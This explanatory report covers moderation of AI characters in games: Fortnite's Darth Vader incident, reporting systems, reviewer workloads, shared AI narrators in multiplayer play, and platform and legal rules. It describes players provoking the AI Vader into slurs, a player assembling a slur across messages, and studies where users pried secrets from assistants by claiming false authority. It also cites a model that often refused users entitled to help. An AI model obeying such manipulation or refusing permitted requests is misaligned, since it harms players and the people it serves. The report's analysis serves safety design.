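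Unity reversed 97 of 615 appealed moderation decisions, or about one in six. The European Commission reports that, across all online platforms, companies reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users in the EU appealed. The error rate across all moderation decisions is probably lower, since people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. Still, a game that offers no appeal will leave many mistakes uncorrected.

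There is less evidence about whether moderation changes behaviour. In January 2024 Roblox began warning English-speaking players when its software detected them breaking a rule in voice chat. Reports of voice abuse per daily user then fell by 53 per cent. Roblox compared reports before and after the change, so some of the fall could have other causes, such as players giving up on reporting. But the company had noticed that many people broke the rules because they didn't know them, and a polite warning can help with that. A game could similarly warn a player who keeps provoking an AI character.

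### Closing a whole server

Roblox sometimes moderates a group instead of a person. In March, Roblox (2026) described a system that examines avatars, text and objects together as one scene. A khaki jacket, a red armband and a raised arm may each be harmless, but an avatar that combines them may be giving a Nazi salute. If the system repeatedly finds violations in one server (a running copy of a game with its own group of players), it closes that server and leaves the others open. At the time, it was closing about 5,000 servers a day.

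Players see their game blur, and then a screen that explains the closure, according to Roblox's *New transparency into proactive safety protections in Creator Analytics*. The method is fast because nobody has to work out who was responsible, but players who had nothing to do with the problem lose their game too. Roblox gave the number of closures without saying how many were mistakes. The system did not yet cover all playtime. The company told Fox News that it wanted to reach that goal, and conceded that "no system is foolproof against bad actors".

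An AI game master could give moderators a reason to close a server, since a scene can go badly wrong before anyone finds the prompt that caused it. But if the AI's lines counted as violations, one player could end the game for everyone by provoking the AI often enough. Moderators would usually do better to silence the character and let the match continue.

### A complaint about the gatekeeper

If an AI gatekeeper on a Fortnite island tells a player that everyone from her country is a thief, she can report it by opening the sidebar and then the menu, choosing to submit a report, selecting "Conversational AI" and accepting. Epic Games then receives a text log of their conversation. Reporting takes perhaps fifteen seconds, and other players can shoot her while she stands still to do it.

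A Fortnite player who reports another player has to select a name and a reason, according to Epic Games' *How to report bad player behavior in Fortnite*. The steps Epic Games lists for reporting an AI character include neither. This makes reporting quicker, but a report about a slur looks the same as a complaint that an AI gatekeeper unfairly refused to open a gate. Staff can't tell which is urgent until they, or a program, have read the log. An optional list of four or five reasons would help a good deal.

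The reviewer then has to find out what caused the gatekeeper's insult. The player may have steered the character into it, in which case the log probably shows how. The developer may have written a persona prompt describing a man who hates foreigners, and the reviewer would need to see that prompt. Or the model may have produced the insult even though neither the prompt nor the player's question invited it. The last cause is the hardest to confirm, because the model may respond differently when the reviewer tries the same words.

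Epic says it uses these logs to improve the model's safeguards. Its instructions don't mention a link for tracking the complaint, like the one players get with a voice report. They also don't mention sending a copy to the island's developer, and a developer who doesn't know about the insult can't correct the persona prompt that may have caused it.

A text log also leaves out the sound of the voice, and some lines are worse to hear than to read. The log includes the player's side of the conversation, so a player who swore at the gatekeeper first may not want to send it.

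### What Epic doesn't keep

Epic keeps no audio or transcripts of unreported conversations with AI characters. Its employees therefore can't browse them later, as Latitude's staff could read players' private stories, and thieves can't steal them. If a child tells an AI wizard about trouble at home and nobody reports the conversation, the company has no permanent record of it.

Epic's parental controls let parents block such conversations but not read them afterwards. Epic Games' *Can I see Fortnite chat history and conversation transcripts?* says that neither parents nor Epic can look up old chats between people. This seems to conflict with Epic's reporting rules, which let players submit private messages up to 30 days old. Epic may mean only that nobody can browse the messages, but it should explain how browsing differs from reporting.

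The lack of transcripts makes some kinds of oversight impossible. After a report about the gatekeeper's insult, Epic can't search for other players who heard it, or check whether he said it less often in the week after a fix than before. It also can't review past conversations for signs that a lonely player has become attached to a character.

Reports are also a biased sample, because they come only from players who heard something bad and objected to it. Players who persuade a character to swear are usually delighted, and are more likely to post a clip than to file a report. Players who receive bad medical advice from a character and are grateful for it won't report it either.

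If a teenager writes about harming herself in a public text chat, software can alert Epic's staff. If she says the same thing to an AI fortune teller, the character is supposed to direct her to professional help, but Epic describes no automatic report to a person. Some players would never confide in a character that might alert the company, and they may benefit from having somewhere to talk about self-harm. That is an argument against automatic reports, but it is stronger for adults than for children, whose text chats Epic already scans.

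Epic could learn more without storing everybody's conversations. It could count each character's blocked lines by type of harm and keep only the totals. It could hold the last few minutes of a conversation on the player's device, as it does with voice chat, so that a player could finish the fight before reporting. Staff could test a fix by sending the reported exchange to the model 100 times. Even if the insult never came back, its true rate could be as high as about three per cent, so they would need many more attempts to rule out a rare fault.

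### Darth Vader, 16 May 2025

The best-documented emergency involving an AI character began at 7 am Eastern time on a Friday, when Epic added a talking Darth Vader to Fortnite. Players who defeated him could recruit him to their squad and speak to him. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash generated his replies, and ElevenLabs software converted them to speech in a copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, the Vader actor who died in 2024. Disney, which owns Star Wars, said the companies had consulted Jones's family closely.

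Epic told Game File that it had written instructions and built filters to stop Vader from giving replies that broke its rules (*AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up*). Children needed a parent's permission to talk to Vader, and players could report him. According to instructions that a Fortnite leaker published, Vader should "never say or repeat any offensive word".

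By 8:30, people were sharing a clip in which the AI Darth Vader swore while complaining about vulgarity. PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* (2025) reports that another clip, containing a homophobic slur, appeared about 40 minutes later. At 11:19, Epic announced that it had pushed a hotfix, a change to a running game that doesn't wait for the next scheduled update. Epic said the swearing "shouldn't happen again".

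Epic also said that the hotfix came within 30 minutes of the swearing in the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader* (2025). The public announcement came almost three hours after the clip was circulating, but Epic may have fixed the problem before announcing it. If Epic was counting from the incident in that clip, the fix was in place by about nine o'clock, though nobody outside the company can check this.

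Epic's first fix addressed Vader's swearing but not the slur. Kotaku reported that players kept getting slurs out of Vader after Epic had removed the expletives. Epic made a separate change for the slur, saying that Vader had been replying to the player's prompt and should no longer respond that way. Fixes aimed at particular words often need follow-up because a filter that blocks one form of a word can miss another, and some offensive words also have innocent meanings.

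Many of his other lines would have passed any list of forbidden words. "Your performance thus far suggests you are adopted," he told one player. He dismissed Pride Month as a fleeting celebration. In a clip that Game File described, he stood near an officially licensed Jeep Wrangler in the game and agreed that the vehicle had little purpose. Epic could not block the word "adopted" without also blocking ordinary sentences, and the company that owns Jeep might have minded his remark about the car more than the swearing.

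Epic also penalized players who kept trying to make Vader break the rules. He would eventually leave the squad, and the player responsible could not recruit him again during that session. This penalty requires no moderator and doesn't affect the player's account record, so it is a proportionate response to people who are mostly showing off. But the rest of the squad also loses Vader, even if they had asked the player to stop.

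Complaints continued into the following week. On 21 May, PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025) described homophobic and racist language. The Epic replies it quoted were from launch day, so the article doesn't establish that Vader was still using slurs five days later. By then the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had filed an unfair labour practice charge against Llama Productions, the company that signs union agreements for Fortnite. The union said Llama had replaced human performers' work with AI without giving notice or bargaining.

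A hotfix could not resolve a complaint about how Epic Games had made the voice. In July 2026, Epic gave developers voices for 36 Fortnite characters, based on recordings by independent actors who had agreed to the creation of voice models. It also said it would approach the unions and the characters' original actors about using the original voices.

If Epic's account is right, half an hour was an impressively short time to diagnose and change a live game. But the problem was unusually easy to notice, because Vader is one of the most famous villains in film, it was his first morning in the game, and popular streamers were broadcasting what he said. Epic could take weeks to hear about a rude shopkeeper on a little-known island.

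Even a fast fix comes after some players have heard the line. A game with 50 million exchanges a day, the figure used earlier to illustrate costs, has about a million every half hour. If one in 100,000 of those exchanges contained the slur, about ten players would hear it before a fix as fast as Epic's took effect.

### After AI characters reached published islands

News outlets do not appear to have reported a comparable case of harmful speech since Epic allowed AI characters on published islands on 30 July 2026. This is mildly encouraging, and Epic has had more than a year to improve its safeguards, but conversations on many separate islands attract less attention than Vader did.

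Players and developers have found smaller faults, such as the slow replies and mistaken refusals in earlier bug reports. In another case, Red Ruin Joni, one of Epic Games' own characters, introduced herself as "Helsie Midnight". Epic found the error in testing before the 30 July update but released the update anyway and planned a correction for 20 August. Developers could not correct her name because Epic had locked her persona.

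Three weeks is a reasonable wait to correct a wrong name, since a rushed change might have caused a worse problem. But the same lock would prevent a developer from correcting a more serious error, and the developer's only option would be to stop using Joni until Epic acted.

### Fixes, from one word to the whole character

Emergency fixes can range from blocking one word to removing a character. Broader fixes are more likely to stop the problem, but they also break more of the game.

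| Fix | Who can order it in Fortnite | What it may break |
|---|---|---|
| Block a word | Epic | Innocent uses of the same word |
| Edit the persona | The developer, or Epic if it has locked the character | Behaviour that depended on the old wording |
| Lock the persona | Epic, for its own characters | Developers' versions of the character, and their ability to correct it |
| Limit usage | Epic, or the developer on one island | Quests that need a longer conversation |
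| Change the model | Epic | Personas that developers tested on the old model |
| Remove the character | The developer on one island, or Epic everywhere | Quests that depend on the character |

If the castle gatekeeper started calling visitors thieves, Epic could block the word "thief" within minutes. But he could still call visitors robbers, and he could no longer tell anyone about the theft of the king's crown, which may be the main quest.

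The developer could instead edit the gatekeeper's persona prompt to say that he is polite to strangers. This might make him so polite that he opens the gate to everyone, so the developer should repeat the old test conversations, including those in which the gatekeeper ought to refuse. The developer could also write a short, bland version of the gatekeeper in advance and have the island's code switch to it when something goes wrong.

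Locking a persona stops developers from changing a well-known character into something its owner would object to, but it also leaves all corrections to Epic. A mistake in the persona affects every island that uses the character, though Epic can repair them all with one correction.

Limiting usage reduces the number of bad lines without fixing their cause. Epic has said it may limit how often players can use AI characters, but because of server capacity rather than safety. A safety limit might allow each player ten exchanges with the gatekeeper per match. This would give people who like to wear a character down fewer attempts, but it would also anger honest players who were close to persuading the gatekeeper to let them through.

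Changing the model affects every character at once. Epic has made one such change since April. Switching models in an emergency replaces a known fault with unknown ones, because the new model may interpret a persona prompt differently or choose a different value in the structured output that opens the gate. Keeping the previous version available would at least let staff return to a model they know.

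If an AI gatekeeper starts insulting players, removing him is the surest way to stop it. But if he is the only way into the castle, removing him also leaves every player stuck outside. A developer can prepare for this by keeping a scripted gatekeeper with a few approved lines, or by putting a lever next to the gate. Staff can then remove a dangerous character immediately and take their time repairing it.

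That should be the usual order when a character encourages self-harm or says something sexual to a child. If a character gets a name wrong, it is better to leave the character in place and wait for a tested correction. Staff should also record who ordered each emergency fix and when someone will review it. Otherwise, a fix that stops the gatekeeper from saying "thief" may still be in place a year later, when nobody remembers the reason for it.

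### How many reviewers a large game needs

If automated checks flagged 0.1 per cent of exchanges for a person to read in the earlier example of a game with 50 million exchanges a day, they would produce 50,000 cases a day. At one minute each, these would take about 833 hours, or seven hours each for about 119 reviewers. To cover all seven days with reviewers who work five days a week, the studio would have to employ about 167 of them, before allowing for holidays and illness.

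The result depends heavily on how much the software flags:

| Share of exchanges flagged | Cases a day | Hours of review | Reviewers working each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 per cent | 5,000 | 83 | 12 |
| 0.1 per cent | 50,000 | 833 | 119 |
| 0.5 per cent | 250,000 | 4,167 | 595 |

The lowest rate has some basis in practice. RoWatcher's *Roblox Content Moderation*, a guide for developers, reports that Roblox flagged about 0.01 per cent of the content people uploaded between February and December 2024. That content included images and sounds as well as text, so an AI character's rate could be quite different. A filter that wrongly flags one good line in 200 would produce the highest rate, even if the characters never said anything bad.

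A minute per case is also optimistic. Some cases may take 20 minutes because the reviewer has to look up the persona prompt and try to reproduce the reply. If 1,000 of the 50,000 cases take that long, the number of reviewers needed rises from 119 to 164.

Fortnite doesn't have this queue, because Epic keeps a transcript only when a player reports the character. If players of the imaginary game reported one exchange in 100,000, its staff would receive 500 reports a day, just over one person's work. Relying on reports saves staff time, but it does so by leaving most of what goes wrong unreviewed.

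Enough reviewers would also need to be working at the busiest times. The 50,000 cases arrive at an average of 35 a minute. If evenings are three times as busy as average, more than 100 reviewers must be on duty then to keep up. With fewer, the queue grows, and a reviewer may reach a conversation an hour after the player has left.

A studio can avoid most of this by putting the most serious cases first in the queue. If one flagged case in a hundred is urgent, such as a character discussing suicide with a player, reviewers would have 500 urgent cases a day, or a little over eight hours of work. One reviewer on duty at all hours, with a colleague to help in the evening, could usually reach these cases within a few minutes. The reviewer could then silence the character and message the player directly while the player was still in the game.

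Staff could check a random sample of the other 49,500 cases. Reading 1,000 would take less than 17 hours and show the share of false alarms to within about three percentage points. Five reviewers a day, including the evening help, could cover the urgent cases and three more could read the sample, so the studio would need eight reviewers a day instead of 119.

The other 48,500 or so flagged exchanges would never get a human decision. If flags also lead to automatic bans, as they did at first in AI Dungeon, the studio has to hire the reviewers.

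## When several players share one AI character

When several players share one AI character, what each player says enters its shared state, the memory and game facts it uses with everyone in the session. One player could therefore turn the castle gatekeeper against the next group to arrive. Players may also differ in age and in the content they accept, and the player who reports an offensive line may not be the one who provoked it.

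In a hypothetical mystery game, an AI narrator leads four players in a search for a miller's missing son. Before play, Lena asks that the story not include drowning. Marcus thinks the boy fell into the millpond and keeps asking the narrator what is under the water. Sam and Ife would enjoy the story with or without a drowning. Marcus isn't trying to upset anyone, since a pond is an obvious place to look, but the narrator has to answer him in front of Lena.

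### Little research on groups of players

Mian and colleagues found no solution to the problems of sharing a character, and the designs they reviewed all assumed a single player. Other studies come close to addressing these problems but do not solve them. *Prompting Destiny* (2026) describes a game that several people could play over a network, but its participants played one at a time. The pilot for *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025), a study of AI characters, had five participants, only two of whom played together. In *Collaborative Storytelling and LLM* (2025), an AI game master ran adventures for a whole party, but language models also played the adventurers.

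CriticaLLM is built for groups, but Berlaimont and colleagues did not ask their nine testers about disagreements between players, and they describe no procedure for players who want to avoid different things. Apparently, no one has published an experiment in which people with conflicting limits share an AI character.

The closest evidence comes from simulated offices. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that each served several imaginary colleagues at once. Models learn mainly from conversations with one user, and the study put everyone's messages into a single user turn, each labeled with the sender's name. In a game that worked this way, only those names would distinguish Lena's wishes from Marcus's.

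Nearly all the models did worse when the users' requests conflicted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out its instructions correctly in 94.2 per cent of cases when the requests agreed and 86.8 per cent when they didn't. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, fell only from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent. In these tests some users outranked others, so each conflict had a correct answer. Lena and Marcus have equal standing, so a conflict between them is probably harder to resolve.

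### One memory or four

With separate memories, the narrator would remember only Lena's conversation when talking to Lena, and only Marcus's when talking to Marcus. Marcus could find the boy in the pond while Lena tracked the same boy through the woods. Both would get the story they wanted, but the four players couldn't agree on what had happened. Separate memories would suit a shopkeeper better, because customers don't need to know how the others haggled.

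Game platforms make some of these designs easier than others. At launch, Roblox kept the last 20 chat messages for each user in a session. Roblox's developer reference page *Generate text* describes a context token that holds a summary of the conversation so far. A later request with the same token continues that conversation, so a developer can keep one token for each player or one for the whole party.

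In Fortnite, one session handles everything players say to a character. A developer who wanted four separate memories would probably need four copies of the narrator in four voice channels. According to Epic Games, a character's conversation history automatically records only what people say to the character and what it says back. If Lena quietly asks Marcus to leave the pond alone, her request won't be in the narrator's history.

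Shared memory keeps the story consistent, but it can lead the AI to apply one player's words to someone else. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *No Attacker Needed* (2026) with harmless instructions to workplace and hospital-records assistants. For example, one user explained that "last year" meant the past 12 months, and the assistant then used that meaning for a later user who meant the calendar year. Across three sets of tasks, such instructions changed later results in 57 to 71 per cent of runs.

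The researchers deliberately paired requests that might interfere with each other, and they used GPT-4o, an old model, so the rate in a game could be much lower. But the same confusion could easily arise if Sam calls the miller "the old man" and Ife later uses those words for the innkeeper.

Removing anything specific to one user before storing a message cut the rate in the workplace chat from 57 to 6 per cent, but on one set of hospital records it fell only from 71 to 33 per cent. In a story, this would also remove too much, because the plot often depends on who promised what to whom.

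Labelling each statement with its speaker does not always stop a model from acting on another user's preferences. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), models sometimes did this even though the prompt named the owner of each preference and described other people's preferences as weak hints.

Memory systems can also lose track of who said what. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) found that the best system correctly answered 46 per cent of questions about long group conversations, compared with 43 per cent for a simple keyword search. They kept only questions that a basic system had failed, so scores on ordinary questions would be higher. They also note that memory systems tend to overwrite an old statement when a new one contradicts it, even if the two came from different people. If Lena rules out drowning and Marcus later says drowning is fine, such a system could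 keep only what Marcus said.

The game should therefore keep players' limits outside the conversation memory. Ordinary code can store the limits, attach them to every request and let only Lena remove hers. Marcus then can't cancel her limit by telling the narrator that she has changed her mind.

### Whose limits apply

Yang, Zhu and colleagues express the task of a shared assistant as a formula. From the actions that the rules allow, it should choose the action *a* with the highest weighted total:

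w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a)

U₁(a) is the benefit of the action to the first user, and w₁ is the weight given to that user's interests. Suppose finding the boy in the pond is worth 3 points to Marcus, 1 each to Sam and Ife, and −4 to Lena. With equal weights the total is 1, so the narrator would prefer this scene to one that left everybody indifferent. If Lena's limit instead rules out the scene, the narrator can't choose it, however much the others would enjoy it.

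A vote has the same weakness as the weighted total, because Lena can lose three to one even after telling everyone what upsets her. Voting works better for matters of taste, such as how much fighting to include. When somebody has ruled out a theme, the strictest player's limit should apply to everyone, as a line does in a tabletop game.

This leaves less freedom as the group grows. Suppose each player has a one in ten chance of ruling out any given theme, independently of the others. A group of *n* players then keeps 0.9ⁿ of the themes. Four players keep 66 per cent, 20 keep 12 per cent, and 100 keep practically none. A large game could reduce the problem by putting people with similar limits in the same session, without showing anyone another player's list.

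Roblox instructs its own model in advance to keep content suitable for all ages in every game and to avoid elements such as horror, according to its *Experiences with Generative AI*. Nobody has to work out whether a child is listening, but a group of adults can't use that model for a horror story.

AI Dungeon's *What are the AI Safety Settings?* lists three levels: Safe, Moderate and Mature. Some of the host's settings apply to every guest, but it is unclear whether the safety level is one of them. If it is, a guest who always plays alone on Safe could see anything the host's Mature setting allows. It would be better to use the strictest level that anyone in the group has chosen, and to tell the host that a stricter setting is active without naming the guest who chose it.

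### Who hears the reply

The narrator could answer Marcus privately, so that he finds the body without Lena hearing about it. But the drowned boy would then be the solution to the mystery, and Marcus would want to tell the others. Private replies are more useful for things the group doesn't need to know, such as one character's dream.

Models also can't reliably keep such secrets. In another test by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, the model held information that only some users had permission to see, and other users tried to get it, for example by falsely claiming authority. The privacy score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7 per cent in the first round to 91.1 per cent by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 per cent for privacy, but only 60.4 per cent for helping the users who did have permission. A narrator that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would keep Marcus's secret but often refuse to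 discuss it with Marcus.

The presence of other users had mixed effects on privacy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score fell three times as far when other users were present as when it was alone with the attacker. GPT-5.2 leaked information in 32 per cent of its conversations alone with the attacker, but in none when other users were present. Developers can avoid relying on the model to keep secrets by leaving players' private discoveries out of any request whose reply the whole group will hear.

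A game could compromise between private and public replies by sending each reply only to the group near the speaker, so Lena could walk away from the pond. CriticaLLM groups characters who are within three squares of one another, either directly or through a chain of neighbours. For Fortnite, Epic Games suggests that developers can add players to a conversation when they walk up to the character. Lena would still miss part of the game because of her limit, which is a good reason not to put the solution in the water.

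### A host who can pause

Letting one person speak for the group seems to make the model's task easier. Yang, Zhu and colleagues had four models arrange meetings, first by talking to every participant and then by talking to one organiser who answered for them all. Success rates were 15 to 32 percentage points higher with the organiser. But the simulated organiser could see everybody's calendar, while a game's host wouldn't know that a player is upset by drowning unless she said so.

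A host is also a player with a stake in the story. If Marcus is the host, he decides whether his own questions about the pond may continue, and Lena has to ask him for a pause. It would be fairer to let anyone pause the narrator and reserve longer restrictions for the host, such as stopping one player's questions for five minutes. The other three players should be able to replace the host. In Fortnite, the island's code can detach Marcus from the conversation without removing him from the match.

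Groups of friends can often work out such rules themselves. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that joined nine existing group chats with about 15 to 20 people in all. The six main groups each developed their own norms. Some had a formal consent process, while others treated Liv as something to test and provoke. But strangers in a short match have little time to negotiate, so they need sensible default rules.

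Each design has its own costs:

| Design | Cost in fairness | Cost in continuity | Cost in freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate memories | Players may get different answers to the same question | The story splits into several versions | Players can't build on one another's conversations |
| Shared memory | One player's words can count against another | Confusions spread to everyone | Players have to watch what they tell the character |
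| Strictest player's limits | One player can decide for all | Planned scenes may have to change | Fewer themes remain as the group grows |
| Vote | A lone player can always lose | A new vote can change the story's direction | The losing side must accept the result or leave |
| Private replies | Some players know more than others | Clues may never reach the group | Players can't discuss some discoveries openly |
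| Public replies | Players hear answers they didn't ask for | Little, since everyone hears the same story | Players may avoid personal questions |
| Host control | The host judges disputes that involve the host | The game may stall if the host leaves | Guests depend on the host's taste |

### Marcus asks about the pond again

For a party of four, the best combination is probably a shared memory, a separate list of limits that applies to everyone, public replies and a pause button for each player.

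When Marcus first asks about the pond, the narrator, which has Lena's limit in its instructions, describes shallow water and small footprints leading into the woods. This answers his question and gives him somewhere else to look. If he asks to drag the pond anyway, the game can send him a private message saying that the group has ruled out drowning. The message shouldn't name Lena, although Marcus can guess that one of three people set the limit, and in a two-player game he would know who it was.

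If he asks a third time, it is no longer an innocent mistake. The narrator can stop answering his questions about the pond and still answer his others. If he keeps trying, the host can detach him from the conversation for a few minutes. If he is the host, Sam and Ife can vote to detach him.

The narrator may still make a mistake. Suppose Marcus asks only what he can see from the mill, and the narrator describes a pale hand under the water. Lena presses pause, and the game removes the line from the shared history and returns to the moment before it. When play resumes, the boy turns up asleep in the woods. Marcus loses a discovery, but he shouldn't get a warning, because he asked a reasonable question.

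### Blame for a line that someone else provoked

Roblox does not penalise users of its own AI services when an acceptable input leads to an output that breaks its rules. This protects players from the kind of ban AI Dungeon issued in 2021 for text its model had introduced. The rule would not apply to Marcus, because a drowning may break Lena's limit without breaking Roblox's rules. A breach of the group's own limits should have consequences only within that group.

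The rule is harder to apply when several people have shaped the reply. Suppose Sam persuades the narrator to use a racial slur as the name of a goblin clan. Ife later asks who lives in the hills and hears the slur. Her question was acceptable, so the rule protects her. If Sam typed the slur, that input broke the rules even if the filter missed it. But Sam may have built the word from pieces over several messages, each acceptable by itself. The rule, read literally, would then protect Sam too. That is a reasonable default for account penalties, since staff would otherwise have to guess at intent, but the game could still stop Sam from talking to the narrator for the rest of the session.

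To decide such a case, a reviewer needs each player's exact words, who said them and when, and how the filter classified them. The reviewer also needs everything else the model received, including the persona prompt, the conversation history and any facts the game's code added. The record should also include the original reply, any replacement and a list of the players who heard it. For spoken games, a short audio clip would help, because speech recognition could turn an innocent word into an offensive one.

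A summary can't replace these records. Roblox's context token holds a summary, which may mention the goblin clan without showing who named it. Fortnite's events can identify the player who prompted a reply, but here that player is Ife, so a reviewer who relied on those events alone would blame the wrong person.

A player's report may also contain other players' messages. Epic Games receives a log with each Fortnite report that covers "the character and player interactions", which could mean only the reporter's conversation or everybody's. The narrower log might leave out Sam's messages, while the wider one would give Epic messages from people who hadn't reported anything. A game could send every message that the model used for the reply, but replace the players' names with letters until a reviewer finds a violation.

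Reviewers could test whether Sam's messages contributed to the slur by running the same request with and without them, the method used in *No Attacker Needed*. If the slur appears in 30 of 100 replies with Sam's messages and in none of 100 without them, the messages almost certainly contributed. The test can't establish that Sam meant to cause the slur. Yang, Zhu and colleagues argue that users of shared assistants should be able to contest decisions. Sam should likewise be able to see the evidence and respond to it before losing an account.

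## What studios, platforms and laws require

A platform's rules mainly determine whether a player loses an account and whether a developer is held responsible for what an AI character said. Epic, Roblox and Valve, which runs the game store Steam, have each published rules for AI in games. California and China have also introduced laws on companion chatbots that cover some game characters. None of these rules or laws requires a person to watch conversations as they happen.

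### What Epic forbids

Rule 1.22 of Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026) covers AI characters and dates from 16 April 2026, according to the company's *Fortnite Developer Rules Change Log* (2026). Developers must not design a persona to give medical or mental health guidance, or to play a date, a romantic partner or any other intimate companion. They also must not try to get around Epic's safety systems, and the persona must suit the island's age rating.

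The ban on medical guidance applies to what the developer designs. It presumably allows an apothecary who sells healing potions, but not a school counsellor who listens to players' real worries. Even if the developer follows this rule, the model can improvise a line in which the apothecary recommends a real drug, and only Epic's filters can stop it.

Epic's general rules allow mild romantic themes, so a gatekeeper character may be in love with a baker, but he may not become the player's boyfriend. The developer of a knight who flirts with everyone would have to guess whether the rules allow it.

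Every developer must also get an age rating by answering a questionnaire from the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which turns the answers into ratings for different regions. Nothing on an island, including its sound, may exceed Fortnite's maximum rating. Characters may occasionally swear mildly but may not use sexual expletives or hateful language.

Some of these limits are much easier to follow with a written script than with an AI character. Islands may not refer to alcohol, so a developer writing dialogue for an innkeeper can just leave it out. With an AI innkeeper, the developer has to tell the model never to mention alcohol, then check how it responds when a player asks for a drink. Epic also bans islands from requesting personal information, so a friendly AI innkeeper that asks a child which town she lives in would break a rule the developer meant to follow.

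Characters may not mislead players about how the system works either. Epic Games gives the example of a character claiming to record a player's voice, since developers can't record it. This probably rules out an AI spy who threatens to play back everything the player has said.

If Epic learns that a developer has broken a rule, it decides on a penalty case by case. The mildest is a warning. Epic can also make the island harder to find, disable content, stop the developer from publishing or ban the account permanently.

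Parents have a separate setting that, according to Epic Games, controls whether a child may speak or write to AI features in any of Epic's products. According to Epic Games' *cabined account*, players who say they are under 13, or under their country's age of digital consent if that is higher, get a restricted account. A parent has to finish setting up that account before the child can talk to an AI character. The system relies on children giving their real age, and because one setting covers all AI features, a parent can't use it to block a character they find disturbing while allowing a harmless one.

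### Roblox's limit on long conversations

Roblox's *Games with Generative AI* requires developers to tell players that they are talking to an AI, at the start of a conversation and throughout the session. If a player expresses thoughts of self-harm or shows signs of a mental health crisis, the model must encourage them to seek support, but the developer doesn't have to alert a person. Roblox offers sample wording that points to crisis hotlines.

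Roblox is stricter than Epic about what it calls extended interactions, and bars anyone under 18 from games that contain them. The rule covers games whose main purpose is continuous conversation with an AI character with no time limit, such as Roblox's example, "Your AI friend". It also covers games in which an AI character remembers a player's conversations from earlier sessions, even if they can only talk for a few minutes at a time.

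Roblox's rule on memory affects AI game masters as well as artificial friends. Suppose an AI game master runs a fantasy campaign every Friday for four 15-year-olds, and remembers that last week they persuaded a miller to hide them from the king's soldiers. A human game master would remember this too, and a campaign makes little sense without memory of earlier sessions. Roblox's rule would not allow the AI to carry this memory into the next session until the players turned 18.

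A developer might avoid the problem by having ordinary code save a few plot facts, such as "the miller is an ally", and give those to the model instead of the old conversation. Roblox might still count this as saving "the context" of earlier interactions, depending on how it reads its own rule. It ought to allow the practice, because a list of plot facts is no basis for emotional dependence, though a record of what a lonely teenager told the miller about school could be.

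This question doesn't arise in Fortnite because Epic clears every character's memory after each round. As a result, neither adults nor children can play a long campaign in which characters remember earlier rounds.

Developers must also declare AI interactions in the questionnaire that Roblox uses to label games by maturity. Roblox last updated these rules on 11 June 2026.

### What Valve asks before a game goes on sale

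Valve sells other companies' games on Steam and doesn't supply their AI models, so it relies on developers to describe what they have built. Valve's *Content Survey* separates material made with AI help during development from material AI generates while the game is running. Developers must explain what guardrails they use to prevent illegal content in the second kind.

This requirement is narrow because it covers only illegal content. A developer doesn't have to explain how a character will avoid insulting a grieving player, ruling unfairly or revealing the murderer in a mystery. Valve's staff compare the developer's answers with the game before release, but they can sample only a little of what an AI character might say. After approval, a developer who wants to change the answers has to contact Steam's support staff and explain the changes. Replacing the language model seems a good reason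 to do so, since it could make the old description of the guardrails wrong.

Players can report illegal content from a live AI system through a button in the Steam overlay, the menu that opens on top of a game. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* describes the button and the January 2026 rewrite of Steam's AI disclosure form. According to Video Games Chronicle's *Valve has ‘significantly’ rewritten Steam’s rules*, the new form includes a specific question about whether a game generates images, audio, text or other content during play. Valve says its team assesses players' reports regularly, but sets no deadline.

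Valve refuses to sell games that generate adults-only sexual content live, because its staff can't check beforehand that the content is legal and that customers will get what they expect. It accepts such content when people have made it in advance, since staff can then check it. But Latitude, which makes AI Dungeon, lets adults generate explicit stories in private.

Valve also suggests that developers cover the cost of each model reply by raising the price of the game, selling a subscription or charging players per interaction. Charging per interaction gives a studio a financial reason to make its characters hard to leave, and Valve's survey includes no question about what the studio will do about that.

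Krafton, NetEase, Tencent and Ubisoft have also built or demonstrated AI characters, but public rules this specific are hard to find from any of them.

### Who answers for the gatekeeper

Suppose an AI-controlled gatekeeper insults a player's nationality, although his prompt describes a polite man and the player only asked for directions. On Steam, the developer would be responsible for the insult. Developers promise Valve that their games contain nothing illegal, though an insult may well be legal. On Roblox, the developer is responsible for anything an outside model says, but is responsible for a line from Roblox's own model only if the developer's prompt or code caused it.

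Epic is less clear about who is responsible for what AI characters say. It runs the model and the filters itself, but tells developers in its rules that "your island is your responsibility". Rule 1.22 concerns how developers design characters, which suggests that Epic wouldn't punish a developer for a line that a reasonable persona prompt did nothing to invite. Epic should promise this explicitly, as Roblox does. Blaming a developer for something said by Peely the banana would be especially unfair, because only Epic can edit Peely's persona.

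Players get the clearest protection from Roblox, which doesn't punish them for a bad output that followed an acceptable input.

It makes sense to hold whoever could have prevented a character from saying something responsible for it. The platform is responsible for the gatekeeper's insult on Fortnite or on Roblox's own model, while the developer is responsible if the character's prompt describes a bigot. A studio that sells its own game on Steam and chose both the model and the prompt is responsible itself, though a player who worked hard to get the insult can also be blamed.

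### California's exemption for video games

Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), California's first law on companion chatbots, in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across multiple interactions.

The operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot platform available in California, must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must publish details of it. The procedure must refer users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it isn't one. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break.

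A bot in a video game is exempt only if it is "limited to replies related to the video game" and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or keep up a conversation about anything unrelated to the game.

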